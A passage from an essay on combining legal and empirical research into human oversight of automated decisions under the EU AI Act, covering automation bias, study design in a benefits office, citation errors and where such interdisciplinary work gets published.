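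Goldenfein also argues that rules on oversight give managers a tool for balancing compliance, efficiency and liability. To test this claim, researchers would need procurement files, contracts and interviews with managers rather than an experiment with caseworkers. They would have to look for decisions in which the three aims conflicted. If a city kept paying for careful reviews after its lawyers had advised that a quick signature would satisfy the law, efficiency and liability would not fully explain its conduct.

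### Practical obstacles

Members of the benefits-office team may disagree about what careful work looks like. The lawyer expects to refine her interpretation as she reads more cases. The human factors researcher wants to fix the hypotheses in advance, because people can find a pattern in almost any data if they look long enough. The organisational researcher may resist a table written before she has spent a day in the office, since fieldwork often shows that the original question was wrong. One workable compromise is to apply the table only to the planned test and report any unexpected findings as ideas to test next.

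Concepts also change in their original fields after lawyers borrow them. Laux and Ruschemeier call the AI Act's definition of automation bias convenient for lawyers but scientifically simplified, and say it does not reflect decades of psychological research. They also caution against relying on the implicit association test in court, because psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. A lawyer who learned about the test from an old law review article might not know about this dispute. Before borrowing a concept, she should look for a recent review and ask a specialist whether researchers still use the concept as she understands it.

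Researchers in other disciplines have the same trouble with law. Anyone who designed a study around the 2021 proposal for the AI Act has to check every provision against the final text and its amendments. Even legal scholars make mistakes. Metikoš's post attributes to Article 14 a sentence about transparency that comes from Article 13 of the proposal. An experimenter who copied the reference would test the wrong duty.

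Combined studies tend to be split up for publication. A law journal may have room for 20,000 words of argument but no reviewer who can check the statistics, while a computing conference may limit the legal analysis to a page. If the team publishes the experiment and the legal analysis separately, readers of the experiment may never learn which reading of Article 14 it was based on. The team can reduce this problem by publishing the protocol and its table as one document and citing it in every later article.

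Some journals publish work that combines disciplines. Floris Bex, who co-wrote the Dutch court study, lists two such articles of his own in his inaugural lecture, *AI & Recht* (2026), one in *Artificial Intelligence & Law* and one in the *Journal of Cross-Disciplinary Research in Computational Law*. His Utrecht professorship connects the university's departments of computing and law, but few doctoral students in law have supervisors from both fields. For students without such joint supervision, Metikoš recommends the Leiden Law Methods Portal, a free website that explains empirical methods step by step, from framing a question to writing up the results. It can teach a lawyer to recognise a missing comparison group, but before planting errors in real benefits claims, she should still find a colleague who has run such a test.
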